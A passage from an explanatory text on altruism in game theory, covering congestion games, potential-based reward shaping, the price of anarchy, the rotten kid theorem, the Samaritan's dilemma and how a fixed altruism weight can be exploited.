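| One road per driver, each extra driver adding less delay, different roads open to different drivers | Not always, and it is hard to check |
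| Routes made up of several roads, some with delays that rise with the square of traffic | Not always, and it is hard to check |

Hoefer and Skopalik show that a pure equilibrium always exists when delays rise in a straight line with traffic. They construct a quantity that falls whenever any driver makes a move it prefers, whatever its altruism weight, so the drivers must eventually settle, although this may take an enormous number of moves. The proof assumes that all drivers add equally to traffic. If some add more than others, as a lorry might, a single altruist can be enough to eliminate every pure equilibrium, even on two identical roads.

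Hoefer and Skopalik also ask how many selfish drivers would have to become full altruists for some best outcome to be an equilibrium. This number is quick to calculate if each driver picks one road from the same set. On networks, it is NP-hard to tell whether the number is zero, even with three drivers and delays that grow linearly with traffic.

### Reward shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

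Prosocial reward shaping adds part of the other agents' rewards to an agent's own in order to change the equilibria. Another common method, potential-based reward shaping, aims to speed up learning without changing them. The designer gives each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close it is to a goal. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives an extra reward of

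γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones.

Over a long sequence of moves, almost all of these extra rewards cancel out. The potential that an agent gains on entering a state is the one it loses on leaving, and only −Φ(s₀), for the starting state s₀, remains. This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best against any given behaviour by the others. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this argument to prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same, however many agents receive the extra reward. (If an episode ends, the final state must have the same potential however it ends, usually zero.)

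Devlin and Kudenko also tested the method on two learning agents in a coordination game. The first agent can choose a safe path worth 9 or a risky one, on which matching actions earn 10 and mismatched actions lose 10. Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of runs. Potentials that encouraged matching raised this to 100%. Potentials that encouraged mismatching reduced it to zero, and the agents took the safe path instead, which is also an equilibrium. But when mismatching earned a bonus that was not potential-based, the agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

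*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any extra reward for moving between states changes the equilibria of at least some games unless it has the potential-based form. The guarantee that potential-based rewards preserve equilibria is still useful to designers who want to add hints without changing the agents' goals. *MARS-RA* (2026), for example, uses potentials to reward agents for their estimated contribution to a team. It relies on a 2012 extension of the proof to potentials that change during training.

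The two kinds of shaping therefore suit different problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, a high enough altruism weight makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which no choice of potentials can do. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, both agents receive the same reward, so an altruism weight would only rescale it, but good potentials led the agents to the better equilibrium every time.

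## When does more altruism lower joint welfare?

Two altruistic players can do worse than two selfish ones, even if both care about each other equally. This can happen in the following game.

| Original game | Column chooses X | Column chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses X** | 4, 4 | 3.5, 0 |
| **Row chooses Y** | 0, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

A selfish player always chooses X, because it gives them 4 instead of 0 if the other player chooses X, and 3.5 instead of 3 if the other player chooses Y. Two selfish players therefore reach a joint welfare of 8, the highest possible.

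Now suppose that both players have an altruism weight of α and both choose Y. If one player switches to X, that player gains 0.5 and the other loses 3, so switching is worthwhile only if α is below 1/6. At any higher weight, both choosing Y is an equilibrium, with a joint welfare of 6. It is still an equilibrium at α = 1, because a single switch would lower joint welfare from 6 to 3.5.

More altruism can lower joint welfare when both players would gain by switching together, but whoever switches first hurts the other. Altruism deters players from making that first switch. A selfish player makes it, and the other player then follows, which leaves both better off.

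Both players choosing X is an equilibrium at every altruism weight, so altruism gives neither player a reason to leave it. The selfishness level, which depends only on the best outcome, is therefore zero. But altruists who already choose Y, perhaps because it used to be the better choice, may keep choosing it.

### Three drivers on long routes

The same thing can happen in congestion games, such as the traffic examples in the previous section. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three drivers, three main roads and three side roads. In one version, the delay for each driver on a main road is 1.5 times the number of drivers there, and the delay for each driver on a side road equals the number of drivers there.

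Every driver has a short route of one main road and one side road, and no two short routes overlap. A driver's long route uses the other two main roads and a different side road. The total delay depends on how many drivers take their long routes.

| Drivers on long routes | Total delay |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 0 | 7.5 |

If all three drivers are on long routes, the first to switch saves 0.5 and adds 1 to the others' total delay. A selfish driver switches, because the short route is faster for them whatever the others do. Drivers with an altruism weight above 1/2 stay on the long routes, where their delay is 2.8 times what it could have been.

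The *price of anarchy* is the joint cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible joint cost. For payoffs, it is the highest possible joint welfare divided by the joint welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy of a family of games is the highest ratio of any game in the family.

If the delay on a main road is 1 + α per driver instead of 1.5, the same construction gives a ratio of

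(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

for drivers with a weight of α. Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved in 2010 that the ratio can't be any higher if all players have the same weight between 0 and 1 and delays rise in a straight line with traffic. They wrote the weight as a prosocial share, which Chen and colleagues converted to the form used here. The worst case therefore rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 3 for drivers who care about everyone equally.

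### Which games get worse?

The table gives the price of anarchy for five families of games in which all players have the same altruism weight. "Linear" means that delays rise in a straight line with traffic.

| Family of games | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing among n players | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | No limit |
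| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion games in which everyone picks one road from the same set | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Linear congestion games with many small users | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

The first four results also appear in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, the 2011 version of the work by Chen and colleagues. The result for games where each player uses one road comes from Caragiannis and colleagues and holds only for pure equilibria.

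In a cost-sharing game, everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its fixed cost. Suppose ten neighbours share a pump costing $20 when a $1 pump would do. A neighbour who buys the cheap pump alone saves $1, but the other nine then pay $2 more between them. Anyone with an altruism weight α above 1/2 will keep paying for the expensive pump. Selfish neighbours can get stuck with a pump that costs up to $10. With α = 1 there is no limit on the pump's cost, because one person's switch adds $1 to the group's total cost however expensive the shared pump is.

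In a valid utility game, joint welfare depends only on which resources at least one player has chosen, and each extra resource adds less the more there already are. Each player receives at least what their own participation adds to joint welfare. Suppose Ann can open a clinic in town A or town B, Ben can open one only in town B, and each town served is worth 1. If Ann serves town B, Ben adds nothing by opening a clinic there too, so he may not open one. Ann then can't raise joint welfare by moving to town A, because town B would lose its only clinic. Joint welfare can therefore stay at 1 whatever their altruism weights, although it would be 2 if Ann served town A and Ben served town B.

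*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* explains why altruism makes no difference in some games. If each player's payoff is exactly what their participation adds to joint welfare, the rest of joint welfare is what the others would have produced without them. Players can't affect that part, so altruism gives them no reason to change what they do. Valid utility games are close enough to this case to have the same upper limit on inefficiency.

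When everyone picks one road from the same set and delays are linear, altruism lowers the price of anarchy, because a player can move from a crowded road to an emptier one without anyone else having to move. But this improvement disappears if players randomise. Chen and colleagues consider equal numbers of players and identical roads, with each player choosing a road at random. With ten players and ten roads, the expected total delay is 19, although 10 is possible. As the numbers grow, the ratio of the expected total to the lowest possible total approaches 2 at every level of altruism.

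### Many small users

If one driver among millions changes route, the effect on anyone else is tiny, but so is that driver's share of total traffic. Chen and colleagues therefore measure effects per unit of traffic. A driver with weight α acts as if the delay on a road were

delay + α × traffic × (increase in delay per unit of traffic).

Suppose one road's delay equals the fraction of drivers who use it, and another road's delay is always 1. Selfish drivers all take the first road, and the average delay is 1. With α = 1/2, drivers treat the first road's delay as one and a half times what it is, so two thirds of them take it and the average falls to 0.78. With α = 1, half of them take it and the average is 0.75, the lowest possible.

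If total delay on each road rises ever more steeply with traffic, small users can't get stuck the way the three drivers do, because even a small shift of traffic towards the best pattern reduces total delay. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the price of anarchy is at most 1/α, even if delays aren't linear.

These results also apply to tolls. A selfish driver who pays a toll of α times the delay they cause others, converted into money, makes the same choices as an altruist with weight α. Such tolls, which depend on current traffic, can therefore keep the three drivers on their long routes.

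### The best equilibrium improves

The price of stability compares the best equilibrium, instead of the worst, with the lowest possible joint cost. Chen and colleagues show that the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2/(1 + α). This limit falls from 2 for selfish players to 1.33 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1. For cost sharing among ten players, the limit falls from 2.93 to 1.96 and then to 1 at the same values of α.

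Their explanation for the opposite trends is that altruists tend to accept more outcomes as stable. A larger set of equilibria can contain both better and worse ones. But altruism can also remove equilibria, as it does with mutual defection in many prisoner's dilemmas.

At α = 1, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium in linear congestion games can have three times the cost of the best outcome. Altruism therefore affects the result more when something else, such as a convention or an agreement, helps players choose among equilibria.

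### When players care only about their friends

People usually care more about some people than others. In *Inefficiency of Games with Social Context*, Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues gave each player a separate weight on every other player. They proved that if all these weights are between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy in linear congestion games is at most 7. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* later lowered this bound to 17/3 (about 5.67) and showed that some games reach it.

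Selective altruism therefore has a worse worst case than either selfishness (2.5) or equal concern for everyone (3). A driver whose friends all use the better road considers how much joining them would delay them, but not how much it would help strangers on the road the driver would leave. A driver who cared equally about everyone would consider both effects.

The size of the problem varies between games. In one type of scheduling game, where each job chooses a machine and wants to finish early, the limit is 4 with or without friendships. In generalised second-price auctions, which search engines use to sell advertising space, the limit is a small constant for selfish bidders. With friendships, the best limit that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues could prove is 2(n + 1), which grows with the number of bidders n. They also found that no limit exists if players may care more about a friend than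 about themselves.

### Gradual changes and jumps

A price of anarchy doesn't describe what happens when a particular group becomes more altruistic, because the worst game may be different at each altruism weight (Milchtaich 2021, *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*). Milchtaich instead keeps the game fixed and studies how its equilibria change with the weight, which he calls comparative statics. A local comparison follows one equilibrium as the weight changes gradually. A global comparison can pair any equilibrium at one weight with any equilibrium at another.

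When a small increase in altruism shifts an equilibrium only slightly, the effect on joint welfare depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) mainly studies symmetric games in which all players have the same altruism weight. Suppose the players start at an equilibrium and switch, one at a time, to some slightly different strategy. The equilibrium is stable if those who switch lose utility on average, whatever the new strategy, and definitely unstable if they gain on average, again whatever the new strategy. As altruism rises, joint welfare rises or stays the same at a stable equilibrium, and falls or stays the same at a definitely unstable one.

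The X/Y game has equilibria of both kinds. When α > 1/6, it also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses X with probability (6α − 1)/(7 + 7α).

| Altruism weight | Joint welfare, both X | Joint welfare, both Y | Chance of X in the mixed equilibrium | Joint welfare, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Not an equilibrium | None exists | None exists |
| 1/4 | 8 | 6 | 6% | 5.74 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 19% | 5.30 |
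| 1 | 8 | 6 | 36% | 5.11 |

It is stable for both players to choose X, or for both to choose Y, at the weights where the table lists these outcomes as equilibria, and joint welfare at each stays the same as altruism rises. The mixed equilibrium is unstable, because a player who becomes slightly more likely to choose X gives the other a reason to do the same. As the theorem predicts, joint welfare at the mixed equilibrium falls as altruism rises.

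The drop from 8 to 6 is a jump between two stable equilibria. Neither turns gradually into the other, so the local theorem doesn't apply. Milchtaich's finding that altruism lowers joint welfare only when equilibria are unstable is true of gradual changes, but not of jumps like this one.

### A game with no good equilibrium to return to

In the X/Y game, altruists could still have chosen X. In slides on the same subject as his 2021 paper, Milchtaich gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which even a little altruism lowers joint welfare and there is no better equilibrium to choose. When rock beats scissors or scissors beat paper, the winner gets 4 and the loser loses 1. When paper beats rock, the winner gets only 1 and the loser loses 4. Both players get 0 in a tie.

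The table shows each player's average payoff in the only equilibrium where both players use the same strategy.

| Altruism weight | Chance of choosing rock | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |

Altruists dislike playing paper because when it beats rock, they gain 1 and the other player loses 4. They remain willing to play it only if the other player chooses rock more often. At α = 0.25, everyone plays rock and every game is a tie.

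Up to an altruism weight of 0.25, the equilibrium isn't stable, because some small changes in strategy would benefit the players who made them. Above 0.25, players stop using paper and mix rock with scissors. This new equilibrium is stable, and payoffs rise with altruism, so strong altruism greatly improves payoffs in this game even though moderate altruism lowers them.

Stability arguments can also show that altruism does not lower joint welfare. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) studies two parties who spend money competing for a prize, such as a government contract. Each party's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If the prize is worth 1, each party with an altruism weight of α spends (1 − α)/4 and is left with an average net gain of (1 + α)/4. Altruism therefore halves the wasted spending at α = 1/2 and eliminates it at α = 1. The paper's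 stability argument extends this conclusion to other costs and other rules for choosing the winner, without solving each game.

### When jumps are safe too

Milchtaich's 2021 paper also has results on jumps in congestion games. These games have a *potential*, a number assigned to each outcome. When one player changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's utility. This potential is unrelated to the ones used in reward shaping. Any outcome with the highest potential is an equilibrium, and Milchtaich proves that joint welfare at such an outcome never falls as altruism rises.

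The X/Y game also has a potential. Starting from both choosing Y, the first player to switch to X changes their own utility by 0.5 − 3α, and the second by 4 + 0.5α. These changes add up to 4.5 − 2.5α, which is positive at every weight up to one, so both choosing X always has the highest potential. The Y equilibrium is only a local maximum, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover players who are stuck there.

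In some congestion games, altruism can't lower joint welfare, whichever equilibria are compared. This holds under two conditions. The first, which Milchtaich calls flow monotonicity, is that players can get from any traffic pattern to any other by switching one at a time, without any road's traffic ever moving away from its final level. The second is that each extra driver adds at least as much to a road's total delay as the last one did. Under these conditions, every equilibrium has the highest potential.

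The three-driver game fails this test. Each main road has two drivers when everyone takes a long route and one when everyone takes a short route, but the first driver to switch from a long route to a short one raises the number on one main road to three.

The problem also disappears when players can split their traffic. In linear games where each player can divide a shipment among several routes, Milchtaich proves that total cost in equilibrium never rises with altruism. In his example with three shippers, it falls from 9.69 for selfish players to 9, the lowest possible, at α = 1/3. Because the shippers can move part of a shipment, they don't have to abandon one route entirely before benefiting from another.

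### How much do the worst cases matter?

A natural objection is that all these bounds describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, which is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. The rise from 2.5 to 3 in linear congestion games does not mean that altruism makes a typical journey 20% longer. Some of the harm is also small. In a two-player example of Milchtaich's, in which both players have the same choice of routes, selfish players always reach the best outcome. At α = 0.75 a second equilibrium appears, with a total cost only a fifteenth higher.

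Players' initial expectations also matter. In the X/Y game, a player with α = 1/2 chooses Y only if they think the other player has less than a 19% chance of choosing X. A player who considers the other's two choices equally likely will choose X at any altruism weight up to one.

In the three-driver game, though, altruistic drivers don't need an especially unlucky start to get stuck on the long routes. Suppose drivers with a weight above 1/2 start on random routes, and then switch one at a time, with each driver picked at random from those who want to switch. They end up on the long routes in a quarter of cases. Their average total delay is about 10.9, compared with 7.5 for selfish drivers, who always end up on the short routes. This game is an extreme case, however.

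Learning doesn't necessarily help either. The price of anarchy for linear congestion games also limits the average delay when players repeat the game and learn to do at least as well as any fixed choice would have done. But this is only an upper limit, so altruists could still learn to stay on the wrong roads.

There is little field evidence on how often this happens. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study, and noted that apparently altruistic behaviour, such as protecting the environment, often has good results. In theory, the problem can arise wherever people have to make large, separate changes and the first to change makes the rest worse off. If the players in the X/Y game can agree to switch together, the problem disappears, because leaving Y for X then benefits both at any positive altruism weight.

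## How do others behave towards an agent they know to be altruistic?

One person's altruism can change what selfish people do. Suppose a selfish child chooses between two actions. The first leaves the parent with $80 and the child with $20, and the second leaves them with $60 and $30. The child would choose the second, which costs the family $10. But if the parent decides afterward how much money to give the child, the child's choice depends on how much the parent would give in each case.

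| Parent | Child ends with, first action | Child ends with, second action | Child chooses | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, or a single altruism weight below 1 | $20 | $30 | Second | $90 |
| Maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts | $50 | $45 | First | $100 |
| A single altruism weight above 1 | $100 | $90 | First | $100 |

A parent who maximises the sum of the logarithms always divides the money equally. The child therefore gets half of the family's total, and does best by making that total as large as possible.

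### The rotten kid theorem

Becker's rotten kid theorem, from *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), concerns a family whose head cares enough about the other members to give money to all of them. Suppose one child can do something that costs him b and brings his sister c. If c is larger than b, the head can give the sister less and pass some of her gain on to him, leaving him better off. Even a selfish or envious child will therefore act to maximise the family's total income. In Becker's view, the head's love is enough to make all the members behave as if they cared about the others as much as themselves.

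In *The Economics of Altruism*, Friedman gives the example of a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. Suppose the kick is worth $3 to him and costs her $9, and their parent keeps all three family members equally well off. The kick lowers the family's total by $6, so each of them must end up $2 worse off. The parent gives the sister $7, paying $2 personally and taking $5 from the boy. The boy gains $3 of enjoyment but loses $5, so he is better off not kicking her.

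The boy's altruism weight is still zero, and he would kick his sister if their parent stopped adjusting the gifts. Anyone who watched him with her might mistake him for a cooperative agent.

### What kind of altruism does it take?

A single altruism weight on money rarely produces this result, because it leads to all-or-nothing giving, as in the dictator game. If the parent's weight is below one, the parent gives nothing, so the child has no reason to consider the family's total.

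The parent who maximises the sum of the logarithms has a weight that depends on how much each of them has. When the parent has $80 and the child has $20, the parent values an extra dollar for the child four times as much as an extra dollar for themselves. This ratio falls to one when they have equal amounts, so the parent stops giving at that point. An inequity-averse parent with g above 0.5 would also divide the money equally.

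The parent doesn't have to value the child's money as highly as their own. If the parent multiplies the child's logarithm by k, the child ends up with k/(1 + k) of the total, unless he already has more. The child chooses the first action if k is above 3/7 (about 0.43). When k is only slightly above that, the parent gives him about $10 after the first action and nothing after the second. Becker's version assumes that the head always gives something, but in this example a gift after the better action is enough to make the child choose it.

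### Where the theorem fails

The parent also has to decide after the child. If the parent makes the gift first, the child keeps it whatever he does, so he takes the second action. The parent foresees this and gives $15, which leaves each of them with $45 instead of $50. Dijkstra (2007, *Samaritan versus rotten kid*) credits Jack Hirshleifer with first pointing out that the order matters. Hirshleifer's example was King Lear, who gave his kingdom to his daughters and then had nothing left to reward them with.

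Even when the parent moves last, the theorem can fail if the child cares about something besides money. Suppose the parent has $80 and the child earns $20 by working or $10 by idling, but leisure makes each dollar he spends worth $1.20 to him. The parent maximises the sum of the logarithms of their payoffs, which again means splitting their money equally.

| Child's choice | Gift | Parent's payoff | Child's payoff | Joint welfare |
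|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $30 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Idle | $35 | 45 | 54 | 99 |

The child idles, although this lowers both the parent's payoff and joint welfare. He gets a larger gift by earning less, and he also enjoys each dollar of it more.

Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, summarises the general condition, which he had derived in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989). For a head who hands out money, each child's payoff has to take the form

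payoff = A × money received + B,

where A and B may depend on what everyone in the family does, but A must be the same for all of them. Economists call this conditional transferable utility, because once everyone has acted, the head can move payoff from one person to another at a fixed rate. The kick satisfies the condition, since it only adds 3 to the boy's B and subtracts 9 from his sister's. Leisure violates it because it raises A for the child alone.

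The condition also requires the head to want each child's payoff to rise when the family has more to share. Bergstrom concludes that the theorem fails in models that are even slightly more realistic. Besides leisure, his examples include choices between spending now and later, and all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move house or have a child. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) extends the result to some further cases, showing that children who can affect the rate may still do what the head wants if the head treats their payoffs as substitutes for each other.

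Bergstrom also describes a parallel dispute in biology. Richard Alexander argued that natural selection favours offspring who maximise their family's reproductive success. Richard Dawkins objected that offspring should value a sibling's success at only half their own. Alexander conceded this, but added that parents are bigger and stronger and can impose their will. In a later genetic model by Carl and Theodore Bergstrom, one gene controls how an animal behaves when young and another how it behaves as a parent. The young tend to serve their parents' genetic interests if the two genes are usually inherited together, but some can blackmail their parents into giving them too much if reproduction often separates the genes.

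### The Samaritan's dilemma

In 1975, the economist James Buchanan described a problem that seems to contradict Becker's theorem. A Samaritan wants to help someone in need, but the prospect of help gives that person less reason to work. The game below has this structure, with the donor's payoff first.

| Original game | Recipient works | Recipient idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor doesn't help** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
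| **Donor helps** | 2, 5 | −1, 6 |

A selfish donor never helps, because helping lowers its payoff by 1 if the recipient works and by 3 if the recipient idles. The recipient therefore works, and joint welfare is 6.

When a donor helps a recipient who works, the recipient gains 2 and the donor loses 1, so helping is worthwhile for a donor with an altruism weight above 1/2. When the recipient idles, the recipient gains 5 and the donor loses 3, so the weight must be above 3/5. A donor with a weight above 3/5 therefore helps in either case. Knowing this, a selfish recipient idles, because with help it gets 6 from idling and 5 from working. Joint welfare falls to 5, and the donor ends up with −1.

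When the donor's altruism weight α is between 1/2 and 3/5, the donor helps a recipient who works but not one who idles. No pure equilibrium exists, because the recipient prefers to idle when the donor helps and to work when the donor doesn't. In the mixed equilibrium, the donor helps with probability 2/3 and the recipient works with probability (3 − 5α)/(2 − 3α). As α rises from 1/2 to 3/5, the recipient's probability of working falls from 1 to 0 and average joint welfare falls from 6.67 to 4.33. When α is above 0.55, joint welfare is lower than it would be with a selfish donor.

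The recipient's own altruism can solve the problem. If the donor helps, idling raises the recipient's payoff by 1 and lowers the donor's by 3, so a recipient with an altruism weight of at least 1/3 is willing to work. Joint welfare is then 7, the highest possible, as long as the donor's weight is above 1/2. If the recipient is selfish, raising the donor's weight from 0.6 to 1 changes nothing.

*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* also finds that the recipient exploits the donor once altruism passes a threshold. The paper argues that this is no dilemma, because the outcome is Pareto efficient and satisfies both players. In the game above, helping an idler is also Pareto efficient in payoffs, only because the recipient then gets 6, the most it can get. But the donor is hardly satisfied, because with a weight of 0.9 its utility is 4.4, compared with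 5.7 if it didn't help and the recipient worked, and 6.5 if it helped and the recipient worked.

*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan didn't assume the Samaritan was an altruist. It adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone can't account for the different versions of the dilemma; the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing in return. In the game above, the donor's payoffs already include a loss from the recipient's idleness.

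### Saving too little

The dilemma can also arise over time. Suppose a daughter has $60 now and nothing later, while her father has $60 to live on later. Neither earns interest. The daughter's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of her spending in the two periods, and the father's is the logarithm of his spending. He places an altruism weight of one on her payoff, and he decides on a gift after seeing how much she has saved.

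| | Daughter now | Daughter later | Father later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish father | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Altruistic father, gift decided later | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| What the altruistic father would prefer | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The daughter saves nothing because her father would give her 50 cents less for every dollar she saved. His altruism works like a 50% tax on saving. The outcome is also wasteful, because she would be just as happy with about $85 spread evenly over the two periods as with $60 now and $30 later, and her father would be $5 better off.

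The father's generosity achieves nothing by his own measure, the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts. That sum depends on the product of the amounts, and 60 × 30 × 30 equals 30 × 30 × 60.

*Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) analyses this kind of free riding between two people who care about each other, between a welfare office and its client, and between two units of an organisation. It compares the problem to Janos Kornai's soft budget constraint, in which an organisation expects someone else to cover its losses. *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) extends Becker's model from one period to two and finds the same inefficiency. The head of the family still decides last, but the children have already overspent by then.

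Expected help can also lead people to invest too much. *Old-Age Income Support, Human Capital Investment, and Efficiency* (Kumar, 2019) models parents who pay for their children's education and children who later support their parents. Expecting this support can lead parents to spend more on education than is efficient.

### Who should move last?

Becker's parent has to move after the child, while Buchanan's Samaritan would often do better to move first. Dijkstra worked out when each order gives altruists the outcome they like best, whatever form their concern for others takes.

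An altruist who moves first can't react to what the selfish person does. This is harmless if the selfish person's action affects nobody else's payoff, because once the gift is fixed, both prefer the same action. In the leisure example, a parent who could irrevocably give $30 in advance would get their preferred outcome, because the child would then have a payoff of 50 from working and 48 from idling.

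An altruist who moves last can adjust the gift, but this is useful only if the selfish person can't manipulate the gift's *price*. Dijkstra defines the price as how much of their own payoff the altruist must give up to raise the other's payoff by one unit. The price is always $1 in Becker's example, but in the leisure example the child can lower it from $1 to 83 cents by idling, which makes it cheaper for the parent to raise the child's payoff.

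| | Selfish person's action affects only their own payoff | Action also affects others |
|---|---|---|
| **Price can't be manipulated** | Either order works | The altruist should move last |
| **Price can be manipulated** | The altruist should move first | Neither order works in general |

Dijkstra's analysis assumes that the altruist can vary the gift continuously and chooses an amount between the extremes. The donor-recipient game has only two levels of help, but the order matters there too. The table shows joint welfare when the recipient is selfish.

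| Donor's altruism weight | Both decide at once | Donor decides first | Donor decides last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 to 3/5 | 6.67 to 4.33 on average | 6 | 7 |
| 3/5 to 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A donor who decides first chooses not to help, knowing that the recipient will then work. This avoids the worst result but gives up the benefit of helping. Deciding last is better only for a donor who cares enough to help a recipient who works, but not so much that they would help one who doesn't.

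### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the donor to promise to help only if the recipient works. But a donor with a weight above 3/5 will want to help even if the recipient idles, and a recipient who knows this won't believe the promise. According to the economics website ProMarket, Buchanan's essay was partly about the "strategic courage" it takes to refuse help in such a case.

A donor who lacks this courage can delegate the decision. A delegate with a weight of 0.55 who decides last would help a worker and refuse an idler, so the recipient works and joint welfare is 7. Even a donor with a weight of one would therefore do well to choose a less altruistic delegate. Delegation fails if the recipient expects the donor to help after the delegate refuses.

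Another approach is to restrict what the recipient can do. *Altruism and Time Consistency* suggests compulsory social security to limit free riding between individuals. If the law made the daughter save $20, she would have $40 to spend now. Her father would then give her $20 later, leaving both of them with $40, as he would prefer.

The donor can also give something that is useful only to people who work, such as tools or childcare. If help were worth nothing to an idler, the recipient would get 1 from idling whether or not the donor helped. Working would then always be better, and any donor with a weight above 1/2 would help.

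Becker's analysis of earmarked gifts shows a limit to this remedy. If the recipient was already buying the good, they can cut their own spending on it and spend the money on something else. In his example, the recipient spends 20% of their income on a good, and a 1% rise in income increases that spending by 2%, so an extra dollar of income raises it by 40 cents. If the donor gives a dollar that must go towards the good, the recipient spends 60 cents less of their own money on it. The earmarked gift has the same effect as cash unless it is larger than the amount the recipient would have spent on the good.

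Becker also suggests that parents may leave much of their money as a bequest so that their children have a reason to behave well while the parents are alive. This avoids King Lear's mistake of giving everything away early, but a child who expects to inherit more if in need also has a reason to save too little.

### What the evidence shows

Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, tested the rotten kid theorem in a laboratory. Parents and children played public goods games, sometimes in groups with their own family. Both contributed more in those groups, which suggests that they cared about their relatives. However, *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* reports that in a 1997 version of the study, children gave less than their parents and generally reduced their contributions as the game went on.

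If parents shared out the winnings afterwards, as Becker's theorem assumes, even selfish children should have contributed everything. The children's behaviour is therefore evidence that the theorem does not describe these families. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because parents may not adjust pocket money to offset small differences in experimental earnings, and children who expected no adjustment would have had no selfish reason to contribute.

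Becker's own evidence concerns an earlier step in the argument, whether donors respond to recipients' incomes. His model predicts that people give less when recipients become richer, and he cites a study by Schwartz of charitable giving in the United States from 1929 to 1966 that confirmed this. The finding supports his account of altruism. It also means that recipients can attract more help by being poorer, which is the incentive behind the Samaritan's dilemma, but it doesn't show whether recipients act on that incentive.

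Some evidence on how recipients behave comes from higher education, which American states subsidise mainly through public institutions. Becker cites a study which found that each dollar of public spending in 1966–67 reduced private spending by at least 75 cents. In 1959–60 the reduction may have been more than a dollar, in which case the subsidies lowered total spending on higher education. Help can therefore largely displace what recipients would have paid themselves, but these figures don't show that students or their families held back in order to attract more help, since anyone offered a cheap place at a public university has a reason to spend less.

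## How can a fixed altruism weight be exploited?

In a donation game where each player can pay $1 to give the other $3, anyone with an altruism weight above 1/3 pays every time. If the partner never pays, after 100 rounds the altruist has lost $100 and the partner has gained $300, whereas two altruists would each have gained $200.

The partner is exploiting the altruist, which here means that it gains at the altruist's expense and can do so only because the weight doesn't react to the partner's behavior. The altruist makes no mistake by its own standard, because with α = 0.5, each payment raises its utility by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, however many rounds have passed.

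### How much can a partner take?

An agent with altruism weight α accepts a loss to itself whenever

own loss ≤ α × partner's gain.

With α at most one, the agent never knowingly gives up more than the partner gains, but its total loss has no limit. An agent with a fixed weight will spend its last dollar as readily as its first, so a partner who makes 100 separate requests can get 100 payments.

As in the dictator game, an agent with a weight below one won't simply hand over money. The partner needs an arrangement in which it gains more than the altruist loses, and it can create one by threatening to harm itself. Suppose the partner has $30 and will destroy it unless the altruist hands over $10. Paying leaves the partner with $40 instead of nothing, so anyone with a weight above 1/4 who believes the threat will pay. A selfish agent would ignore it. The recipient in the Samaritan's dilemma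 does something similar by idling, but it needs no threat because idling benefits it once the help is certain.

### Exaggerated gains

The most an altruist will lose to do a favour depends on how much it believes the partner will gain. Suppose a partner would gain $10 from a favour but claims it would gain $40. An altruist with α = 0.5 who believes the claim will accept a loss of up to $20. If it loses the full $20, the pair loses $10 overall, even though the altruist's weight is well below one.

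A partner who reports m times its true gain changes the agent's effective weight from α to α × m. Joint welfare can fall if α × m exceeds one. An agent that expected everyone to exaggerate fourfold could lower its weight to 1/4, but it would then refuse to spend $30 to help an honest partner gain $100.

This is the problem of units from the first section, except that the partner now picks the unit. Villin and Dimitrakakis confine everyone's payoffs to one interval, which caps the largest claim, but a partner with small gains can still claim the maximum. Charging for the favour would work better, because a partner who had to pay the altruist's $20 cost for a $10 benefit would decline. However, a selfish agent could offer the same terms.

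### Threats that an altruist won't carry out

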